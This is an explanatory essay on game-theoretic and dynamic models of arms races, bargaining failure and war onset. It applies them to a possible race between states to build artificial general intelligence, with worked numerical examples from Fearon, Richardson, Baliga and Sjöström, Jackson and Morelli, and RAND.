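# Modelling arms races and the outbreak of war under rapid technological change

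## Arms races, war onset and the bargaining view of war

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability, each partly in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships from 1897 until 1914, when they went to war. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a far larger race in nuclear weapons during the Cold War but never fought each other directly. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races and wars tend to occur together. They study the question by building formal models of how states make decisions and checking those models against past disputes. This work has a new use because some analysts expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the military balance between states quickly.

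War onset means the start of a war, as distinct from its length or death toll. A power shift is a change over time in a state's chance of winning a war, or in what it could win by threatening one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish preventive war from preemptive attack by the fear behind each. A declining state begins a preventive war to avoid bargaining later from weakness, and it may have years to decide. A state launches a preemptive attack because it expects the other side to strike at once and because striking first helps, and it may have only hours to decide.

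### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the options open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the example below, two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's first in each cell, and higher is better.

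| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though it gives each side 1 and mutual restraint would give each 3.

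If the reward for racing against a restrained rival falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the extra weapons cost more than the lead is worth, A prefers to restrain when B restrains (3 against 2) but still prefers to race when B races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race, and the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. With these payoffs, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain.

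What could stop the race depends on which game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, A races even when it is certain that B will not, so reassurance achieves nothing and the payoffs have to change, for instance through inspections and penalties. In a coordination game, reassurance might be enough, and one would expect two governments to reach the better outcome by talking.

Baliga and Sjöström show how states that want peace can still end up attacking each other, using a model in which the hostile choice is to attack and striking first brings an advantage. Each state faces a small chance that its rival is a true aggressor, which will attack whatever the other side does. States that would lose little by attacking therefore attack out of fear. This raises the danger for states with slightly more to lose, so they attack too, and under some assumptions the fear spreads until every type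 of state attacks. Talks can make peace more likely, but in general only a binding treaty removes the risk of this spiral.

### Fearon's puzzle

States have more options than a two-by-two game allows. They can divide territory, pay each other and trade one issue against another, which makes war harder to explain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) states the problem in the form that most later work has adopted. Because war destroys lives and property, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented them from reaching that agreement.

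Several familiar explanations of war do not show why states fight when they could bargain instead. The absence of a world government means that nothing prevents states from using force, but it does not explain why they would choose war over a deal with smaller losses. It is also not enough that a leader expects the gains from a war to exceed the losses, since some bargain might bring the same gains with fewer losses.

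An example with illustrative numbers shows why such a bargain should exist. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A will therefore accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both states prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and these splits form the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, A's share in this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

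The width of the range is the sum of the two costs and does not depend on p. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, as wide as before. A technology that makes one state stronger therefore changes the terms of the peace, but it gives neither side a reason to fight if the change is complete and both can see it. A technology that lowers the costs of war narrows the range. With p at 0.6, cutting each side's cost to 0.02 shrinks the range to between 0.58 and 0.62, which leaves little room for error in the bargaining.

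Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Neither state may prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And the prize must be divisible. The last assumption looks the weakest, because the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or link the dispute to other issues. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war in any case. Two states could agree to toss a coin for the throne, and the obstacle would be that nothing binds the loser to accept the result.

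The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon leaves out cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs, though he thinks these cases are very important in practice. A wide bargaining range therefore doesn't prove that a particular government will settle within it.

### Why bargaining still fails

Fearon argues that only two things can reliably keep rational states from a deal that both would prefer to war. One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A knows that it has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and that fighting would cost it 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. It does not know B's cost of fighting, which is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. If A demands 0.7 of the prize, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only when its cost is 0.3, and otherwise fights. Demanding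 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average, which is more than the 0.7 it could get for certain. A rational A therefore demands 0.9 and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

A could ask B how much it minds fighting, but A knows that B would claim to mind very little whatever the truth. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was true but had little effect on what Berlin believed. States can make their words more credible by mobilising troops or signing alliances. A less determined state would be afraid to send such signals, often because they bring war closer, so they are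 more convincing than words alone.

States hide their strength as well as their resolve. In February 1904 Russia's leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved in a decade. It could not have convinced the Russians of its strength without revealing how it planned to win. In the example, suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A will not take less than 0.5 and B will not concede more than 0.4, so there is no bargaining range.

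Hidden strength is a harder problem for bargaining than hidden willingness to fight. Baliga and Sjöström note that if both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to it, and each side will prefer its share to war, however much or little it minds fighting. If the balance is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong state will fight unless it receives a large share, and a weak state will therefore pose as a strong one. An unreleased AI system would be hidden strength of this kind, because satellites can photograph a rival's data centres but cannot show what runs inside them.

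Fearon's other reason for war, the commitment problem, does not depend on private information. A deal that both sides would accept fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 next year, and they agree that A will permanently receive 0.6 of the prize. Next year A could expect 0.8 from a war after costs, so it will reopen the agreement and B will have to concede at least that much. A would gladly promise now not to demand more, since it does not want to fight while it is weaker, but no court can enforce the promise. If B would lose more from all the worse bargains to come than from fighting today, it attacks today, even if it does not expect A ever to attack. Powell later stated this condition in a more general form.

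Preemptive attack also stems from a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace but cannot credibly promise not to shoot each other in the back. He doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Before 1914 the European powers had been at peace for years with the same weapons, and they worried about who would strike first only late in the crisis. Fearon gives more weight to preventive motives and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Other scholars use the First World War as their standard case of preemption. After a century of archival research, historians still have not settled which motive mattered more, so analysts should not expect to identify motives easily during a crisis.

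### Why AI raises the question

Much of the argument about AI and war concerns speed because of the commitment problem. A state that expects its relative power to decline slowly can adjust its bargains and forces, but a sudden decline may leave it only one chance to act. The feared cause of such a decline is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people on most economically or militarily relevant mental tasks.

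*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views of the danger. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and he warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon, in another chapter, doubts that AGI would bring any sudden military leap over a nuclear-armed state. Such a state can disperse its weapons, use decoys or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, and the attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike that has to work the first time. If he is right, a state with a second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike) has much less to fear from a rival's lead than in the simple model, though his argument is less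 reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

It also does not settle what leaders will believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also attribute the risk of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Four researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined six ways in which AI might contribute to a war, including preventive attack and lower costs of aggression. They judged all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence and ordinary crisis management would still restrain leaders.

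### Five questions

Disputes like these often run together questions that need different methods.

| Question | Methods that address it |
|---|---|
| Will states race? | Equations for military build-ups; games of technology racing |
| Will the race lead to an attack? | Bargaining models of preventive war; models of sabotage and of first-strike pressure |
| When would the attack come, and from whom? | The same models, with measurements of power and of how fast it is changing |
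| How probable is war? | Statistical tests on past disputes; base rates; forecasts |
| How large would it be? | Statistics on the size of past wars; wargames and simulations of escalation |

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a series of games to study whether states will race. He finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. Predicting whether a race will lead to war requires a further model in which a state can choose to attack. An attack may also fall short of war, for example if a government sabotages a rival's data centre and meets no armed reply.

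Estimating the probability of war is even harder than explaining it. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, a bargaining model can identify when war is possible, but the frequency of war has to be estimated some other way. Statistical studies usually estimate it from dyad-years (one pair of states observed for one year), and forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Both methods need comparable cases, and there may be few for a power shift as fast as the one some analysts expect from AI.

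## Modelling a military build-up

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also compiled statistics on the size of wars, devised the standard mathematical model of an arms race just after the First World War. It has one equation for each state:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of states A and B, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l measures how strongly B reacts to A's. *Lewis F Richardson*, a profile from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes this part of the model as the threat. The coefficients a and b represent the burden, because a state that already has many weapons finds it harder to pay for more. The constants g and h are grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

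### When Richardson's race settles

The race stops when neither level is changing, so that x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Suppose A then adds one unit. B's resting level rises by l/b, and A responds to that rise by adding kl/(ab). Each response is smaller than the last and the race dies out if kl/(ab) is below 1, but the responses grow and the race never settles if it is above 1. The race is therefore stable when ab > kl.

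With the illustrative values a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, the outcome depends on k and l. If k = l = 0.5, then kl is 0.25 and both states settle at 20, where 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k = l = 1.2, then kl is 1.44 and the arms levels grow without limit. Two states that start with no arms would then each have about 86 units after five years, 320 after ten and 2,680 after twenty. The equations contain no budget limit or decision to attack that could interrupt this growth.

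Near the threshold, an analyst with a few years of noisy spending data could easily confuse a race that will settle with one that will not. With k = l = 0.9, each state has 18 units after two years, and with k = l = 1.1 it has 22. After twenty years the figures are 86 and 639.

Richardson tested his equations on military spending before 1914, and many researchers have since fitted them to other rivalries. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) describes these attempts as generally unsuccessful. Greece and Turkey should be a favourable case, since they are hostile neighbours with long records of spending. The paper found some long-run link between their military budgets, but not the kind that Richardson's equations require. India and Pakistan fit better, and PRIO reports some evidence of a race between them, but the apparent race disappeared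 when Oren (1994) accounted for the level of hostility between the two countries.

One likely reason for the poor results is that k and l change when governments, alliances or technologies change, but are fixed in the usual regressions. Another is that budget data do not show why states arm. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou argue that research on Greece and Turkey has stalled because researchers have struggled to capture motives, which distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups.

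The equations also leave out choice, because A reacts to B's arms automatically, without considering how B will respond to A's. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) therefore treats the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country picks a high or low share of military spending. It estimates how likely each country was to choose either level, given both countries' current choices.

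Repetition can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states play the earlier example every year, and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. A state that cheats gains one extra unit this year (4 instead of 3) but loses two units in every later year (1 instead of 3), so restraint is the better choice if each state values next year at least a third as much as this one. If cheating can go undetected for two years, the minimum fraction rises to about 0.58. The threat stops working if cheating gives a state a permanent lead, since its rival can no longer punish it.

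### Fear, trust and restraint

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains how states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. The steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, so they arm in response. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the military advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

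| | Weapons reveal their purpose | Weapons do not reveal their purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | A dilemma exists, but modest forces keep each side safe |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can identify an aggressor by what it buys | Peaceful states must buy the same weapons as aggressors |

AI probably belongs in the right-hand column. A system that finds flaws in software could help a state repair its own networks or break into a rival's. It is much less clear which row AI belongs in.

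Jervis represented the security dilemma as a coordination game, but the game does not explain why two governments that both prefer restraint would fail to achieve it. He attributed the failure partly to leaders not understanding the spiral they are in. Andrew Kydd (1997) explained it without assuming any misunderstanding. In his model, some states are greedy and want war, others seek only security, and neither side knows which kind it faces.

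Baliga and Sjöström, in their survey of the causes of war, present this idea as a game in which a state must mobilise before it can attack. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that peace is worth 0.5 to a security-seeking state, war between two mobilised states is worth 0.3, and being attacked unprepared is worth 0.1. The state expects its rival to mobilise, whether that rival is greedy or security-seeking. If the state mobilises too, they fight and it gets 0.3. If it holds back, a security-seeking rival will leave it alone and a greedy one will attack. Holding back is better as long as the chance of a greedy rival is below one half.

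Restraint of this kind is convincing because it is dangerous and because a greedy state would not want to give up its chance to attack. In Kydd's original model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

### How a few aggressors can start a race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that builds bears a cost c, and it gains m if its rival has not built. A state that does not build loses d if its rival does. Each state knows its own c but not its rival's. This cost is political and psychological as well as financial, so it differs between leaders.

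If a state thinks its rival will build with probability p, it should build when c is below (1 − p)m + pd. Suppose c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, with m = 0.5 and d = 12. These numbers are illustrative. The unravelling then goes as follows:

1. A state with c below 0.5 builds whatever its rival does. Only 5 per cent of possible states are like this.
2. Every other state now knows that its rival will build with a probability of at least 0.05. It should build if c is below 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.075, which raises the share that builds to about 11 per cent.
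3. With p at 0.11, the same calculation raises the share to 17 per cent. Further rounds take it to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69 and 84 per cent, and then to every possible state.

Both states are certain to build, although 95 per cent of possible states would have preferred mutual restraint. The leaders reason through the whole sequence before anyone has built a weapon, so the race can start without an earlier incident. As in Richardson's equations, it keeps escalating because each response is larger than the one before, here by a factor of 1.15.

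The unravelling is complete whenever F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or less. The uniform distribution in the example meets this condition, but a distribution with fewer low-cost states may not. If F(c) is (c/10)², for example, only 0.25 per cent of states always build. The sequence then stops when about 0.3 per cent are building, and an equilibrium with almost universal restraint exists alongside one in which everyone builds. Baliga and Sjöström also note that the unravelling needs distrust on both sides, so it cannot occur if everyone knows one state's motives.

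Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which cheap talk, meaning messages that neither bind the sender nor directly change its payoff, helps with this problem. Every state wants its rival to restrain itself, so every state would claim to be peaceful if states didn't also differ in how much they want to know what the rival will do. The most aggressive and the most peaceful states send a friendly message. Those in between send a hostile one, because they mainly want to match their rival's choice, and a hostile message from either side makes both sides' choices predictable. Both states restrain themselves after two hostile messages, and both build after one hostile and one friendly message. After two friendly messages, the peaceful states restrain themselves and accept a small risk that the other side is lying.

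The unravelling stops because the friendly group no longer contains the moderately tough states, through which fear had spread. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of a race can fall almost to zero if aggressors are rare enough, though in the numerical example they have to be very rare. The table shows the solutions to the equations for smaller and larger values of m. Changing m also changes the share of states that always build.

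| Value of a one-sided lead (m) | States that always build | Chance that neither builds, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 0.05 | 0.5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 1 | 10 per cent | This equilibrium no longer exists |

Without talk, the chance that neither state builds is zero in every row. Friendly messages are therefore worth having, but they expose peaceful states to deception. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for the following year, and Germany refused. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. A British government that judged by words alone would have trusted Germany more then than in 1912, but Hitler later abandoned the agreement.

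If m is larger than every possible c, every state builds regardless of what its rivals do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma that talk cannot change. In the AGI race that Frelinger and Mueller fear, leaders expect a lasting lead, so m is very large. Evidence that the lead would be small or short-lived might therefore encourage restraint more than assurances of goodwill would.

### Arming when war is possible

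The 2004 game ends once the states have armed, so it does not include the decision to attack. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) adds that decision. Two states choose how much to arm, observe each other's forces, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose again in the next period. When the cost of war is intermediate, the states randomise between different levels of arms, and there is some chance of war in each period.

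A simplified example with three levels of arms shows why no single level keeps the peace. Suppose a state can conquer its rival only if it has the high level and the rival has the low one. If both states were sure of peace, neither would pay for the high level, because the middle level is enough to deter an attack. But if neither has the high level, the low level is as safe as the middle one and costs less, so both would choose it. Either could then gain by choosing the high level and attacking.

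In this example, a low level of arms costs nothing, a middle level costs 1 and a high level costs 3. A conqueror gains 8 and its victim loses 10. A state is indifferent between the three levels when its rival chooses high with probability 0.1, middle with probability 0.65 and low with probability 0.25. If both states choose with these probabilities, the chance of war is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 5 per cent, because war breaks out only when one state has high arms and the other has low arms. Jackson and Morelli call states with high, middle and low arms hawks, deterrents and doves. They proved that every symmetric equilibrium in the middle range of war costs includes all three.

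Higher stakes make war rarer in this example. If the conqueror's gain and the victim's loss both double, the chance of war falls to 1.25 per cent, because fewer states risk staying weak and fewer heavily armed states find a victim. War also becomes rarer in Jackson and Morelli's model when extra arms do more to decide who wins. States are not necessarily better off, since they may spend more on weapons.

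An example in their 2007 working paper shows how wide the middle range can be. Each state earns 100 a year and values next year's income half as much as this year's. Its chance of winning a war is its share of all arms. The winner gains half of the loser's future income, and the loser loses everything. If war costs each side more than 50, the states can disarm and live in peace. If it costs less than 12.5, they each spend 37.5 on arms and fight at once, because a war spares them from paying for arms every year. In the middle range, between 12.5 and 50, war is possible but not certain.

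Few governments choose their defence budgets at random, but Jackson and Morelli suggest that the mixture can describe a world in which different states hold different levels of arms, or a state's uncertainty about its rival's decision. Their assumption that states arm at the same time is a stronger one. In an earlier model by Powell (1993), states take turns to arm, so each can answer the other's build-up before it is too late, and peace lasts indefinitely. Jackson and Morelli's version would be more realistic if military technology advanced faster than rivals could respond.

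They also considered states that can sometimes settle a dispute with a payment and a binding promise not to attack. As settlements become more likely, war becomes rarer overall, but more states choose the high level of arms and fewer the middle one. Settlements benefit weak states, which can sometimes buy off an attacker, but not heavily armed states, because the payment only matches what they could expect from war. Staying weak would then be the best choice for everyone unless heavily armed rivals became more common. War is therefore more likely than before when a settlement is impossible.

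### When more weapons make war less likely

Nuclear weapons complicate the link between arming and war because a state can lose a war and still destroy much of its enemy. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) studies this case with a dynamic model of a missile war. It finds that arms races and disarming races can each lead to either war or peace, depending on the forces each side starts and finishes with.

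A much simpler calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. Two states have M missiles each, and each missile fired in a first strike destroys f enemy missiles on average, leaving the victim with M(1 − f). Suppose 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter any attack, while an attacker might accept retaliation from 20 or fewer. With f = 0.5, two states with 30 missiles each are in danger, because only 15 would survive a first strike. Two states with 200 each are safe from attack, because 100 would survive. Building up from 30 to 200 therefore makes war less likely, and disarming back to 30 would reverse that effect.

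Equal growth matters here. If A stays at 200 missiles while B builds 380, a first strike by B leaves A with only 10.

In 1986, Thomas Mayer challenged Intriligator and Brito's conclusions by varying their conditions for attack and deterrence. He found that, in most versions, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-total disarmament was still dangerous if security depended on the ability to retaliate, but mutual reductions to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might lower it. Intriligator and Brito agreed in their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986), that a theoretical model's results depend entirely on its assumptions. Their original finding therefore shows that more weapons can bring peace, but not how often they do.

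Uncertainty about the other side's behaviour further weakens the case for large arsenals. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) found that weapons always deter when both sides have complete information. When each side is unsure what the other will do, adding weapons can help peace at some arsenal sizes and harm it at others, and unequal strength sometimes makes peace easier to keep. The missile model also assumes only two nuclear powers. A third could attack whichever had used up its missiles, or join one against the other.

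### When quality matters more than quantity

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Richardson's equations cannot easily represent such a change. Sheikh and Aslam point out in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that the equations treat each country as a single actor with one uniform kind of weapon. A modeller could add obsolescence to a and b as a yearly loss of stock. If a fifth of each stock becomes useless every year, a and b in the runaway example rise from 1 to 1.2, and the explosive growth becomes a steady climb. In the model, then, rapid obsolescence slows a race, but in practice it can wipe out the leader's advantage and encourage rivals to compete.

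Jackson and Morelli's model works better here, because the chance of winning can depend on quality as well as on spending. But it assumes that each state sees the other's strength before deciding whether to attack, which is plausible for warships and much less so for software. Baliga and Sjöström's survey uses work by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) to describe what happens when states arm secretly. If states never expected war, they would have no reason to buy weapons that nobody could see. But if both were unarmed, either might gain by arming secretly and attacking, so war must sometimes happen.

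The 2004 arms race game does not require a count of weapons, and it applies to new technologies as well as old ones. A modeller has to estimate how much a state would gain from a lead, how much it would lose by falling behind, and how reluctant rival leaders are to build. However, the game covers only the decision whether to build, and it cannot show whether the weapons will lead to an attack.

The missile calculation is old but still useful here, because f directly represents weapon quality. Two states with 200 missiles each were safe when f was 0.5. If better sensors and targeting raise f to 0.9, only 20 missiles survive and an attacker might accept the retaliation. Each side would need 1,000 missiles to restore the old level of safety, and if f reached 1, equal arsenals of any size would be unsafe. Intriligator and Brito likewise concluded that a race in quality can make crises less stable.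 Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike amount to a claim that f will stay well below 1.

A modeller studying an AI race would do best to use the 2004 game for the decision to build and the missile calculation for the effect of the build-up on nuclear deterrence. Richardson's equations remain useful for describing spending by stable rivals whose weapons change slowly. The most important numbers in the AI case are the value leaders place on a lead and the share of an enemy's forces that new technology could destroy, and past military budgets contain little information about either.

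## Modelling a technology race with a shared risk of catastrophe

A race to develop AGI differs from a build-up of weapons in two ways. The first state to succeed may gain a large prize that a rival cannot win back by spending more later. Haste also endangers everyone, because a state that neglects safety could lose control of its AI system and cause a catastrophe at home as well as abroad. Each government must therefore weigh the prize against a danger that its rival can also create.

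### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later papers build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, and when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

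The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for illustrative values. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Only its own skill | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 78 per cent |
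| Everyone's skill | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. In the first column, two such teams take full care. A team that cut its care by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 0.05, but the extra risk of disaster would cancel the gain.

A team that knows it is narrowly ahead cannot take full care without risking defeat. Suppose the leader's skill is 0.3 above its rival's and e is 1. If the leader took full care, the rival could win by dropping its own care to just under 0.7, and a 70 per cent chance of success is better than certain defeat. To make overtaking not worthwhile, the leader has to cut its care to 0.3, which raises the risk of disaster to 70 per cent. But full information isn't always the worst case. In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, they are safer knowing everyone's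 skill than knowing only their own.

Only the relative values of the outcomes matter in this model, so a worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. If a safe win is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −1, defeat is half as far below a safe win as disaster is, so enmity, e, is 0.5. Teams therefore take more care as the possible disaster gets worse.

In later work, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which competitors can learn more by waiting before they use a risky technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

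The Armstrong result is a poor argument for secrecy, because the teams in the model choose their level of care once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If each firm can hide its progress for a fixed period, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Governments that watch each other for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms than to Armstrong's teams, although a sudden discovery that a rival is nearly level could still lead to the corner-cutting that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

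### RAND's threshold for racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, from loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers.

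With the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Country accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.2, and arriving first is worth 80 more than arriving second, so accelerating is worth 16 before c is subtracted. In general, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. With c = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 66 instead of 60 by accelerating against a restrained rival, and 50 instead of 34 by accelerating against one that accelerates. With c = 30, it is a coordination game. Accelerating is still better when the rival accelerates (30 instead of 14), but worse when the rival is restrained (46 instead of 60).

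Crossing the threshold therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Compared with accelerating, a country that keeps to baseline gains c − 16 if its rival does the same and loses 16 if its rival accelerates. It should keep to baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 16/c. This required chance falls as the catastrophe gets larger, from 53 per cent when c is 30 to 16 per cent when c is 100.

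The two governments also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 30, and each knows the other's view. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does, so the more worried one will too, because a payoff of 30 is better than 14. The RAND paper assumes in its model that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and acknowledges that different perceptions could change their choices.

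### Racing over many rounds

In each round of the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. They could agree to keep to baseline and to accelerate permanently if either cheats.

Take the case where c is 10, which was a prisoner's dilemma, and ignore the interim returns for now. A country that cheats gets the extra 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, which has probability 1 − p. Cheating is therefore worth 50 + 16(1 − p), while continued restraint is worth 60. Restraint is better if p is above 0.375. If p is 0.9, cheating is worth only 51.6.

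This depends on detecting cheating quickly. If a rival could accelerate unnoticed for k rounds, the chance of AGI arriving in that time would be 1 − p^k, and cheating would be worth 50 + 16(1 − p^k). Restraint fails if cheating can stay hidden for at least ten rounds when p is 0.9, or at least two when p is 0.5. Agreements to restrain development are therefore easier to enforce when AGI is far away, and better monitoring matters more as it approaches.

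The returns countries earn before AGI arrives can strengthen or undermine the agreement. With p at 0.9, they can expect nine rounds of these returns. Suppose each country earns 1 more per round when both accelerate than when both keep to baseline, and a lone cheat earns the same extra 1. Cheating is then worth 51.6 + 9 = 60.6, and restraint fails. Abraham and colleagues find that a long wait makes cooperation possible if careful development earns more during the wait. Current profits from AI products could make it more realistic to assume that faster development earns more.

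The model also gives AGI the same chance of arriving in each round whether or not the parties accelerate. Acceleration affects who is likely to get there first but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If it did shorten the race, the parties would have less time to detect cheating and respond, so the calculation above may make restraint look too easy.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which a May 2026 revision retains. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. The system works safely with probability π and is worth V to the leader. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D. In a winner-takes-all race, the follower gets nothing from a safe system but still loses D if the system fails.

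Suppose, for illustration, that π is 0.8, V is 20, I is 8 and D is 100. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12, and the follower's is −0.2 × 100 = −20. Deploying brings an expected loss, but following brings a larger one. Doubling D to 200 lowers the payoffs to −32 and −40 but leaves the difference at 8, because both states bear the same expected loss from catastrophe. A state therefore prefers leading to following whenever V is above I/π, which is 10 here, however large D is.

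A state that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. That threshold is 35 when D is 100 and 60 when D is 200. Tan calls the range between this threshold and the lower one at which states actually deploy the "suicide region", because states in it deploy despite expecting to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The thresholds are subtracted in the wrong order in one of the paper's propositions, but the result follows from the paper's equations.

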